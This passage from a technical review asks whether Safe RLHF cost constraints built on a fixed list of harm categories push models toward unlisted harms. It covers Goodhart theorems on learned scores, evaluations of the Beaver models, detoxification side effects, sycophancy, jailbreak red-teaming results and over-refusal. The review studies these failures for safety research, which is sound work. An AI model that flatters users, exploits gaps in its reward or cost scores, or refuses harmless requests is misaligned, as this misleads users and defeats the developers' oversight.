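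Safe RLHF matches some of these assumptions. To the extent that the cost model fails to generalise beyond its list of harms, the training signal omits things people care about. The omitted attributes can also get very bad.

The assumption of competition is much more doubtful. In the three-answer example, the model has to give up either reward or the man's well-being, but only because of the numbers assigned to the answers. Writing a secure login page and avoiding violent threats don't compete for any scarce resource, so a model can do both. Competition is more plausible between honesty and the kind of helpfulness that annotators reward, since a pleasing falsehood can be more persuasive than an awkward truth.

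Safe RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from the reference model and stops each round early. Both keep training away from the extreme that the theorem describes, and the recommendation example suggests that an incomplete objective can do good before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose regularly updating the objective as one remedy. Safe RLHF trains new scoring models in every round, but from the same 14 categories.

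### Errors in a learned score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later examined whether a penalty for straying from the reference model can limit the effect of errors in a learned score. It treats the score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often very large errors occur.

If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, the penalty fails because a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and gaining no true value. It does this by giving answers with very large errors slightly more often. If answers with scores above $t$ receive a total probability of about $c/t$, they raise the average by roughly $c$ however large $t$ is, while the divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero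 as $t$ grows.

Weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true value if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound.

The available measurements are fairly reassuring about extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models. The scores of one, Starling 7B-alpha, roughly followed a bell curve across 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the ones they found were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would increase divergence by over 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03 points. They did not test any cost models.

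The assumption that error is independent of true value is the weak point for harm-category lists. A cost model's error on the flattery is only a few points, far smaller than in the heavy-tailed case, but its error depends on the kind of answer and is larger for unlisted harms than for refusals and listed harms. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. In their example, errors average zero at every level of true value, but only middling answers have any error. The highest scores then go to middling answers with positive errors, so picking the top scorers brings no gain in true value.

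These theorems therefore neither predict displacement in Safe RLHF nor rule it out. They do show that a penalty on divergence doesn't by itself guarantee that a faulty score is safe to optimise.

### When caution spreads across topics

The best argument against displacement is that a language model doesn't choose its answer to each prompt independently. Refusals get the lowest cost score on many prompts and are worded much the same each time. A network that learns to refuse requests for threats may well start to refuse, or answer more carefully, on other topics where its answers sound similarly hesitant, including topics missing from the list. The constraint would then reduce unlisted harm too.

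To show this with the example, suppose instead that half of the prompts allow a refusal or threats, and the other half allow a refusal or flattery. The scores are the same and the limit is −3. Without the constraint, the model never refuses, and the true harm is 5 on both halves.

| How the model refuses | Refusals on threat prompts | Refusals on flattery prompts | Harm from threats | Harm from flattery |
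|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no constraint) | 0% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Separately on each topic | 88% | 0% | 0.63 | 5 |
| Half as often on flattery prompts | 82% | 41% | 0.88 | 2.94 |
| Equally often on both | 78% | 78% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If caution spreads fully, the constraint cuts the harm from flattery by more than three quarters, even though the cost model scores flattery as safe. Harm from threats is somewhat higher than with separate refusals, because the extra refusals on the other topic lower the average cost, so the constraint allows more threats. Total harm is still far lower.

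Some evidence is consistent with this. When Dai and colleagues asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed several, while Beaver-v3 declined on principle. Beaver-v3 also refused to discuss murder weapons, and ended that refusal with an unprompted offer of crisis support. But these were red-team prompts, so Beaver-v3 may have been trained on them.

Liu and colleagues measured Beaver-v1 on 2,000 BeaverTails test prompts and found an average cost of −11.64 and an average reward of 0.39. Their own supervised starting model, built on Llama 2, had an average cost of 10.63 and an average reward of 1.78. Frequent refusals would produce a very low cost and a low reward, but so would dull, harmless answers, and the averages aren't enough to distinguish them.

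The reward works against this spread of caution. In the example, a model that refuses equally often on both topics earns an average reward of 0.61, while one that refuses only where the limit requires it earns 1.44. Training favours the second model as soon as the network can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Caution is therefore likely to spread furthest early in training, when the model still refuses indiscriminately, and to shrink back towards the listed harms as later rounds recover helpfulness.

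## Has a shift toward unlisted harm been observed in trained language models?

The published results for the Beaver models neither show a shift toward unlisted harm nor rule one out, because the people and models that judged Beaver's answers mostly used the 14 harm categories the cost model is based on. In an outside test, Beaver-v1 was safer in every category than a model without safety training, but it improved least on the harms the list covers least. Researchers who reduced a measured harm by other methods have sometimes found that an unmeasured one got worse. Those methods all differ from Safe RLHF, and in some of the studies the increase in harm has another likely cause.

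### What the Beaver results measure

Dai and colleagues measured harmlessness in four ways. The table gives the change from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 on each measure and shows where the harm-category list enters it.

| Measure | Change from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Where the list enters |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' safety labels | Harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% | Crowdworkers presumably applied the 14-category rule |
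| Pairwise comparisons by people | +238 Elo points | The team wrote some of the prompts for the 14 categories |
| Pairwise comparisons by GPT-4 | +268 Elo points | GPT-4's instructions name the 14 categories |
| Unified cost model | Costs moved from an even split around zero to mostly below zero | The model learned from 14-category labels |

An Elo rating summarises many pairwise comparisons. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 238 points wins about 80% of the comparisons between them. The four measures agree, so listed harm almost certainly fell.

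Crowdworkers' labels can't show whether unlisted harm rose if they cover only listed harms. Suppose that 53 of 100 answers from Alpaca-7B contain listed harms and another 10 contain unlisted ones, and that training leaves 2 of the first group and all 10 of the second. If good answers or refusals replace the other 51, the total falls from 63 harmful answers to 12. If flattery, which is not on the list, replaces 30 of them, the total falls only to 42. Crowdworkers who follow the rules would report the same drop in both cases, from 53 to 2.

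Crowdworkers marked 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers unsafe, which limits how common unlisted harms can be if crowdworkers sometimes flag them. If they flag one in ten answers with such a harm, at most about 24.5% of all answers can contain one, because a tenth of that share is 2.45%. If they flag half, the limit is 4.9%. The figure sets no limit on a harm that they never flag, such as the login page that leaks a database.

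GPT-4's harmlessness comparisons may also reward helpfulness. Dai and colleagues tell GPT-4 that an answer that satisfies the 14 factors should score above 5 out of 10 for harmlessness, and should then try to give more helpful information. Neither praising the man who thinks his colleagues read his thoughts nor refusing to answer him violates any of the 14 factors, so both answers should score above 5. Because the refusal offers less help, GPT-4 might rate the praise as more harmless.

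GPT-4 also compared the models on helpfulness, under instructions to look for accurate information. It could therefore mark down a false historical claim, but as poor quality rather than harm. It is less likely to mark down flattery, because it was also instructed to favour answers that engage the user "effectively and pleasantly".

The red-team prompts in the evaluation set make the test harder but not much broader, because, as in training, they use new tactics to draw out familiar harms. In one case, Dai and colleagues asked for a Python program that uses race to decide whether someone is a good government official, and Beaver-v1 wrote it. The code is a new way of expressing discrimination, which is on the list. The researchers picked these prompts because they had drawn harmful answers from an earlier Beaver model, so the low rate of harmful answers is more impressive than it would be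 on ordinary prompts.

### An outside test with different categories

In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested Beaver-v1 and five other open models on 24,250 questions. They divided eight broad risk categories into more than 2,000 specific topics and had GPT-3.5 write questions on each. GPT-3.5 then rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 100.

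The table compares Beaver-v1 with Alpaca. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the fraction of the gap between Alpaca's score and 100 that Beaver-v1 closed.

| Category | Alpaca | Beaver-v1 | Gain | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical conduct | 43.3 | 86.9 | 43.6 | 77% |
| Crime | 37.0 | 76.7 | 39.7 | 63% |
| Physical and psychological harm | 57.2 | 82.1 | 24.9 | 58% |
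| Privacy | 44.0 | 74.4 | 30.4 | 54% |
| Bias | 75.5 | 84.0 | 8.5 | 35% |
| High-stakes professional advice | 63.9 | 71.2 | 7.3 | 20% |
| Misinformation | 67.1 | 72.4 | 5.3 | 16% |
| Environmental and social ethics | 66.0 | 71.0 | 5.0 | 15% |

Beaver-v1 scored higher in all eight categories, so this test gives no sign of displacement. The three smallest gains are in the areas that the BeaverTails list covers least. The list has no category for environmental harm, and it covers misinformation and professional advice only where they touch on safety, law or ethics. One would expect this pattern if the safety training had strong effects on listed harms and weak effects on others.

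Zhang and colleagues built their Alpaca from Llama 2, while Beaver-v1 descends from the original LLaMA, so the comparison isn't a clean before-and-after test. A weaker starting model could have lowered Beaver-v1's scores in areas that depend on knowledge, such as misinformation and professional advice. Comparing Beaver-v1 with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on example answers without reinforcement learning, shows a pattern similar to the table's. Beaver-v1 scored 22 points higher on crime and 21 higher on unethical conduct, but the two models scored within 1.4 points of each other in the three areas where Beaver-v1 gained least over Alpaca.

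The test also provides little evidence about the harms for which displacement is most plausible. Zhang and colleagues designed the categories around users with improper intentions, so hardly any question would resemble the shop owner's request for a login page. Some questions rest on a false premise that a flattering model would accept, which is close to the case of the deluded man. But the category scores combine these with five other styles of question, so they can't show how Beaver-v1 handled the false premises.

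The researchers also tested five-round conversations in which a trained red-team model asked the questions. Beaver-v1 and Llama-2-7B-Chat moved from safe to unsafe answers less often than the less thoroughly aligned models. This is some evidence about harms that appear over several turns, but the opening questions came from categories such as bias, crime and privacy, where the models' safety varied most. The reward model that judged the answers was trained partly on PKU-SafeRLHF, so it may miss harms that are not on that dataset's list.

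A further experiment supports the idea that caution spreads. Zhang and colleagues took 3,808 questions that another model, Zephyr-7B-beta, had answered badly, paired each bad answer with a safer one, and added these pairs to about 62,000 training examples. The retrained model was safer on two datasets from outside the training distribution, but it also refused 16.0% of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, up from 2.8%. This added caution may also prevent some unlisted harms, although flattery and insecure code rarely follow questions that look dangerous.

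### Side effects of detoxification

Work on toxic language offers cleaner before-and-after comparisons of a model. "Detoxification" means making a model less likely to write insults, threats and slurs, usually with a classifier that scores text for toxicity. The classifier plays much the same role as the cost model in Safe RLHF, and its score leaves out many other harms.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents with high toxicity scores. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They gave each model toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% with the standard model to 41% with the strictest training filter, and to 8% when they also filtered the model's output.

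Human raters confirmed that the detoxified models were less toxic on average. But the models had become worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, so detoxification had increased bias, an unmeasured harm.

After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as highly toxic. Once a measured harm is rare, the texts that still score high may be mostly classifier mistakes, in which case further training against the score brings little benefit. The same could happen in later rounds of Safe RLHF, since the cost model matched the safety labels less often after the first round.

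Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar effect when they applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. They measured the model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets; higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

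Stronger detoxification widened the gap. GeDi, another detoxification method, combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 prompts, half of them in African-American English, with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations for the African-American English prompts and tended to change the subject.

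Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the classifiers' training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the classifiers learn to associate the names of these groups with toxicity. A model that avoids text the classifiers rate as toxic therefore also avoids some harmless text by or about these groups.

This meets the definition of displacement, because the treatment that lowered one harm raised another that the score left out. The mechanism differs from the flattery example because the toxicity classifiers scored harmless text as harmful, whereas the cost model in that example scores a harmful answer as safe. A Safe RLHF cost model could make the classifiers' error too. If it gave high costs to harmless answers that mention Muslims, the constraint would push the language model towards evasive answers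 on the subject.

Like harm that builds up over many turns, this unfairness would not show up in the label on any single answer. It appears only when many answers to different groups are compared.

Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards. Of the four methods that Xu and colleagues tested, only fine-tuning on non-toxic comments changes the model by training it, and it was the only one whose output crowdworkers did not rate as less fluent than the original model's. The evidence is strong that using a flawed score to change a model's behavior can harm people the score doesn't cover, but weaker on how large the effect would be under reinforcement learning.

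### Overt and covert bias

Racial bias is a closer parallel to a listed harm going away while a related one remains. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), among others, found that models trained to follow human values can look unbiased when asked directly but still show bias in indirect tests. That finding alone would mean training failed to reduce the hidden bias.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment training can also make implicit racial bias worse. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version further trained for alignment. Both versions share the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from the later training. They wrote 9,232 prompts in two styles. Explicit prompts ask how far the model agrees that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Implicit prompts ask the model to pair the words itself.

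| Test | Score without bias | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

In this experiment, training nearly removed the bias that is easy to ask about but sharply increased an unmeasured bias that is harder to ask about.

How much harm the rise represents is less clear. When names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, replaced the words "black" and "white", the aligned model gave biased pairings only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. With an explicit reference to colour, it gave them 93.6% of the time, almost the same as in the original test. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model reads the ambiguous words as colours, so its safety training doesn't take effect and its answers still follow the stereotype. Arguably, though, a model that reads the words as colours isn't expressing a view about people,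 even if its pairings reflect old prejudices in the language.

The researchers also replaced the activations for "black" and "white" in a smaller aligned model, Llama 3 8B, with activations from a sentence that is clearly about race. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports their account of how the model processes the words, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, because both sides would expect fewer biased pairings once the model represents the words as racial terms.

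The aligned model had also gone through several kinds of further training, so the comparison can't show whether the same training lowered the explicit bias and raised the implicit bias.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one bias increases others. They applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for untargeted biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 tests.

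Their score combines bias with coherence, which makes the 31.5% hard to read as a rise in bias. The formula is

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50},$$

where LMS is the share of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one, and SS is the share in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If the treatment lowers its LMS to 85 and leaves SS at 60, the score drops to 68, although the model is no more biased than before.

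Chand and colleagues also looked at the stereotype score alone and found many cases where the targeted bias fell and another rose, so at least some of the effect is real. In other cases the untargeted bias fell too. None of the four methods is reinforcement learning, and only one changes the model's weights, so the study mainly shows that a model's biases are hard to alter one at a time.

### Harms that rise during human-feedback training

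Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used training closer to that of Safe RLHF. They trained four models, including LLaMA-7B, the base model for Alpaca and Beaver, on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers in a supervised step. The researchers then applied either reinforcement learning against a reward model or direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that needs no separate reward model. They tested each model before training, after the supervised step and at the end.

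| Property | Test | Average change | Step with most of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% | Supervised |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | Supervised |
| Privacy | Revealing details that the user asked it to keep secret | Up 12% | Reinforcement learning or DPO |
| Ethics | Failing to recognise 983 immoral acts | Down from 57% to about 39% | Both |
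| Toxicity | Toxicity of continuations of toxic prompts | No clear change | None |

The models got better at recognising immoral acts, which is close to what the harmlessness comparisons teach, but worse in three other respects. The researchers compared each model with its own earlier versions, so training caused these changes.

The results are much weaker evidence that a safety constraint causes such changes. Li and colleagues used a single reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, with no cost model or cost limit. Most of the rise in stereotyping and most of the loss of truthfulness came from the supervised step, before any score was used. The rise in privacy leaks did come mainly from the later step, but probably because comparisons of helpfulness teach a model to do what the user asks. The same fault could arise in Safe RLHF through the reward model, with or without the constraint.

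Li and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy explains the rise in stereotyping. Their test counts how often the model agrees with biased statements, so a model that has learned to agree with users would score badly even if its tendency to produce stereotypes unprompted had not changed. If they are right, the same training would also make the flattering answer to the deluded man more likely.

The best-known case of a missed harm of this kind is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that its usual tests had looked good, but that it had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It named a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. The update was not a product of Safe RLHF, and nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that pressure on a measured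 harm caused the flattery. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in measurement rather than a shift from measured to unmeasured harm. The BeaverTails categories also omit sycophancy.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test for displacement by extending the proposed relabelling test from cost models to language models. They would withhold one or more BeaverTails categories, train a cost model on the new labels, train a language model against it, and use the original categories to count how often the withheld harm occurs in its outputs.

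The choice of which category to withhold matters because an answer can belong to several. If the researchers withhold non-violent unethical behaviour, an answer also marked for violence stays unsafe, and only answers with no other mark change to safe. A good candidate therefore has many answers that no other category covers. Rare categories, some of which make up less than 6% of the unsafe data, would probably have too few such answers.

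The harmlessness rankings need relabelling too, or the cost model would still learn from the old order that the withheld harm is bad. Where the new labels make one answer safe and the other unsafe, the safe one has to rank as less harmful. Where both answers are now safe, the researchers can keep the old order to simulate annotators who notice the harm although no category fits it, or shuffle the order to simulate annotators who miss it. Running both versions would cover the range from a visible harm, such as cruelty, to one that few annotators would spot, such as insecure code.

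The researchers would then train three models from Alpaca-7B with the same reward model. The first would train on reward alone, the second would add a cost model based on the full list, and the third would add a cost model based on the shortened list. Comparing the third model with the other two would show how the constraint affects a harm that its list leaves out. The table gives three possible outcomes, with made-up numbers for the share of answers that contain the withheld harm.

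| Reward only | Full list | Shortened list | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 45% | Displacement |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | The constraint has no effect on the withheld harm |
| 30% | 5% | 12% | Caution spreads beyond the list |

The first and third models need to be compared because a difference between the second and third would only show that the category was useful. In the second and third rows, the model trained on the shortened list is more harmful than the one trained on the full list, but the constraint hasn't made anything worse.

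The comparison should also be between equally helpful models. A model trained on reward alone for a long time may comply so readily that every kind of harm increases, and comparing it with a less helpful constrained model could hide displacement. Researchers could save checkpoints of each model during training and compare those that people rate as equally helpful on ordinary prompts. Ratings on harmful prompts would be a poor way to match the models, since a more complete answer to such a prompt is often more harmful.

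The test would need far more prompts than the ten per category in the BeaverTails safety evaluation. Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, would take about 680 answers from each model. With ten answers, the same rise would be half an answer. Reinforcement learning results also vary from run to run, so researchers would have to repeat the training several times with each setting.

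Some existing studies contain parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues have separate scores for categories that the list barely covers, but no unconstrained model with the same origin as Beaver-v1. Li and colleagues have models from before and after training, but no cost model. The experiments that hold out categories when testing classifiers don't train a language model against the classifier, so they have no model whose behavior could shift toward the missing harm.

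Even a well-run version would probably underestimate displacement toward harms that are actually missing from the list. Questions about a withheld category would still share the hostile style of the rest of BeaverTails, so a model that had learned to refuse hostile questions would often refuse these too. A request for a login page or a message from a lonely user lacks that style. The researchers could partly address this by testing the same three models on flattery, emotional dependence and insecure code, using judges who know what to look for and prompts from well-meaning users.

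## Which changes to the constraint, the labels or the list help with missing categories?

A change to Safe RLHF helps with a missing category only if it worsens the score of answers that do the unlisted harm. Most published variants change how training enforces the limit but not the learned cost, so if the cost model gave a flattering answer −3 before, it still does. Longer lists and an "other" box can raise the cost if someone notices the harm. The most encouraging results come from an OpenAI experiment that rewarded good behaviour in general and improved models in areas outside the training data, although it used neither a cost model nor a cost limit.

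### Stricter limits on the same cost

Let $H$ be an answer's true harm, on the same scale as its learned cost $C_\psi$. The average true harm of a model's answers is then

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}[C_\psi] + \mathbb{E}[H - C_\psi].$$

A guarantee about the average learned cost bounds the first term but not the second. When the model always flatters the man who thinks his colleagues read his thoughts, the first term is −3 and the second is 8.

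*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest. During training, it requires the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to stay under the limit. It then runs the trained model on the remaining prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. The paper proves that the chance of returning a model whose average learned cost is over the limit is at most a value the developer sets, such as 5%.

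Flattery passes this test more easily than a mixture of refusals and threats. Always flattering has an average cost of −3, and so does suggesting threats an eighth of the time and refusing otherwise. The mixture's costs have a standard deviation of 2.65, so with 500 test prompts its 95% upper bound is about −2.8, which is above a limit of −3, and it fails. Flattery costs −3 every time, so its upper bound is exactly −3 and it passes.

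HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on the harmlessness rankings alone, without the safety labels. The leaky login page therefore has no safe label directly lowering its cost, but annotators who follow the BeaverTails rules still have to rank it as less harmful than the page with the vulgar joke. If they rank it correctly against a secure page 73% of the time, its cost settles about 1.0 above the secure page's, a small gain over the 0.8 gap when the loss includes the labels. Without labels, zero also no longer marks the border between safe and unsafe answers, which makes a limit on the average cost harder to interpret.

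*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), is based on first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that the share of answers above any given cost level be no larger than in the reference model. The training objective approximates this condition.

The strict rule would help somewhat in the three-answer example. Suppose the reference model refuses half the time and suggests threats the other half. The cost model scores flattery −3 and a refusal −4, so replacing refusals with flattery would raise the share of answers above −3.5 and break the rule. The rule would also prevent the model from using flattery to offset more threats than the reference model gives, which a limit on the average allows. But the model could still replace every threat with flattery, and the true harm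 would stay at the reference model's 2.5.

### Variants without reinforcement learning

Several variants replace reinforcement learning with DPO, which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers. In constrained DPO (C-DPO), Liu and colleagues score both answers in each pair with existing reward and cost models and generate new preferences from $R - \lambda C$. They run DPO on these preferences and adjust $\lambda$ according to how far the average cost is from the limit. Their preferred model stayed within the limit with an average reward of 4.26, while ordinary DPO had an average reward of 6.16 but an average cost of 12.45. C-DPO gives a better trade-off between the two learned scores but doesn't correct the scores themselves, so the new preferences favour flattery over threats whenever the old scores do.

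The primal-dual method of Du and colleagues needs no separate cost model. It first trains a model on the helpfulness pairs, then uses that model in place of a reward model while training on the harmlessness pairs. The method therefore trains the language model directly on the rule that every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one. Its guarantee covers only the cost that the annotators' choices imply.

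SafeDPO, a 2025 method that Du and colleagues describe in a sentence, works on pairs of answers with safety labels. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them before running DPO. If annotators preferred the threats to the flattery because they found them more helpful, the swap teaches the model to prefer flattery, since the threats are unsafe and the flattery is labelled safe. If they preferred the flattery to a refusal, both answers are labelled safe, so SafeDPO keeps the order and again teaches the model to flatter the man.

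Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, applies the cost limit without retraining the language model. It uses a small set of prompts to find the value of $\lambda$ at which the average learned cost meets the limit. The frozen model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and LARA keeps the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. The link between $\lambda$ and the average-cost limit holds for methods that choose among complete answers, but $\lambda$ is only a heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token. LARA would choose flattery as readily as Safe RLHF does, but it makes a better list easier to apply, because developers who train a new cost model only have to recalibrate $\lambda$.

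### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change both the constraint and the cost model. They replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight $\lambda$ and penalise the model only when its average cost is over the limit:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\, 0\big).$$

According to Pandit and colleagues' theorem, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The bound appears too tight by a factor of two. Breaking the limit can raise the average reward by as much as $2R_{\max}$, so a policy that exceeds the limit by up to $2\epsilon$ can still be optimal. In practice, they use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by experiment. The theorem covers the average learned cost, and they state that their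 objective doesn't enforce safety for each answer.

In the three-answer example, the fixed penalty favours flattery more than Safe RLHF does. Under Safe RLHF, the kind reply that suggests seeing a doctor beats flattery until the multiplier falls below 0.5, because the kind reply has a lower cost. The fixed penalty gives no credit for lowering the cost further once a model is within the limit. Flattery scores 2.5 and the kind reply scores 2, so training favours flattery at every $\lambda$ above 1/14.

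Pandit and colleagues' new cost model could assign higher costs to some unlisted harms. They fine-tuned the last six layers of a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 question-answer pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Their rule counts an answer as unsafe if it contains information that could cause harm or help someone break the law, whatever the user intended, and it has no category list. This would cover advice on a legal practice that ruins a river, which the 14 categories leave out, but probably not praise for a delusion, which contains no dangerous information. The training data are narrower than the rule, because the unsafe examples are answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training.

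Pandit and colleagues dropped the rankings because they think comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero. They argue that five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons.

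The effect they want to remove would be useful for unlisted harms. Suppose annotators correctly ranked the leaky page as worse than four secure ones, each with a cost of −4. If each label counted only once, the leaky page's cost would settle at about −1.2 instead of −2, and it would rise above zero if the secure pages' costs were −1.

The same experiments suggest that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts strongly to alarming words, since it scored a refusal as unsafe when the refusal called social engineering dangerous and unethical. A score that depends on such words would miss harmful answers that contain none, like praise or a working login page. On 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the old cost model rated only 94 safe, while the new one rated 786 safe and experts agreed in 714 cases. This is hard to reconcile with the very low average cost that Liu and colleagues measured for Beaver-v1,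 so the two teams may have used different thresholds or prompts of very different difficulty.

### Longer lists, severity levels and an "other" box

Adding a category, unlike tightening the limits, lets an annotator who notices the leak label it unsafe. In the earlier example, this changes the push on its cost from −1.23 to +0.77. But it works only for harms that someone has thought to add, and each extra question gives annotators another chance to make a mistake. If an annotator wrongly answers yes to 0.5% of the questions about harmless answers, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless answer gets a false "unsafe" label 7% of the time with 14 categories and 21% of the time with 46.

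Generating the training data with language models avoids some of this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with 46 written policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Earlier open guard models had roughly 9 to 14 categories. Language models wrote the training prompts, including harmless prompts that matched the topic and vocabulary of each harmful subcategory. The smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, higher than that of any other open guard model in the comparison, including one with 27 billion parameters.

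This approach gives rare harms as many examples as common ones, which would help with categories like animal abuse that BeaverTails underrepresents. But HaloGuard reads only the user's prompt. The shop owner's request for a login page is harmless, so HaloGuard will not flag it, however long its list of harmful requests. The same method could generate answers for a cost model, which would be a more direct remedy.

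Severity levels help less. Suleymanov and colleagues note that PKU-SafeRLHF grades unsafe answers on three levels, which could separate a vulgar joke from a bomb recipe. But annotators grade only the harms they recognise, so the leaky page gets no grade.

An "other" box lets annotators mark an answer as harmful when no category fits and describe the problem. NVIDIA's Aegis datasets, which developers use to train guard models, include such an option. Developers could treat a tick as an unsafe label or leave the pair's label out of the loss until someone has reviewed it. An unsafe label would raise the leak's cost instead of lowering it, while leaving the label out would not change it. Leaving it out is safer when annotators often disagree about what belongs in the box, because a mistaken tick then does little damage.

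If annotators can tick a box for unlisted harms and describe what they saw, the description may be more useful than the tick. If thirty annotators independently write that an answer encourages a lonely user to depend on the model, the developers have a new category to add and thirty examples for the annotators' guide. The catch-all for unethical conduct in BeaverTails doesn't ask annotators for a description.

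The effect of an "other" box depends on how many annotators tick it. If ticks become unsafe labels and 30% of annotators tick the box for a given harm, the label term alone gives a cost of about −0.85, which still counts as safe. At 70%, the cost is about +0.85. Annotators might tick the box that often for visible harms such as emotional dependence, but almost certainly not for insecure code unless they were programmers.

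### Red-teaming between rounds

Safe RLHF already uses red-teaming to find new problems. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added red-team prompts that trained the cost model on new ways of asking for harmful information, such as role-play, and on answers that refuse and then give the information anyway.

The additions did not make the Safe RLHF model robust even against listed harms. Pandit and colleagues tested it and a model trained with their own method on 120 jailbreak prompts that neither had seen in training. Their new cost model judged 98 of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, compared with 14 of the other model's. In one case, the Safe RLHF model warned that money laundering is illegal and then described how to do it. The new cost model learned from similar jailbreak data, which probably favours the model trained with their method.

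Red-teaming of this kind widens the range of prompts much more than the range of harms. Dai and colleagues don't say that their red-teamers searched only within the 14 categories, but annotators would still have labeled a response safe if its only harm was unlisted.

Finding an unlisted harm without changing the list can make the cost model worse, because it replaces missing examples with mislabelled ones. If a red-teamer got the model to praise a delusion in 50 conversations, annotators following the current rules would label most of those answers safe, and the next cost model would learn to score such praise as safe.

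Red-teaming would help with missing categories if a successful attack could add a category to the list as well as a prompt to the training data. The attackers would also need to pose as ordinary users. For example, a programmer could request small pieces of code and check them for flaws, and a psychologist could write as a lonely person over many turns.

### Graders that read a written policy

A grader that reads the policy each time it judges an answer doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. CourtGuard, the debate system of Suleymanov and colleagues, first searches the policy documents for the passages most relevant to the answer. One language model then argues that the answer is harmful and another defends it, usually for two rounds. A third rates the threat from 1 to 3 on each of two scales, one for breaches of the policy and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe,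 4 is borderline and anything lower is safe.

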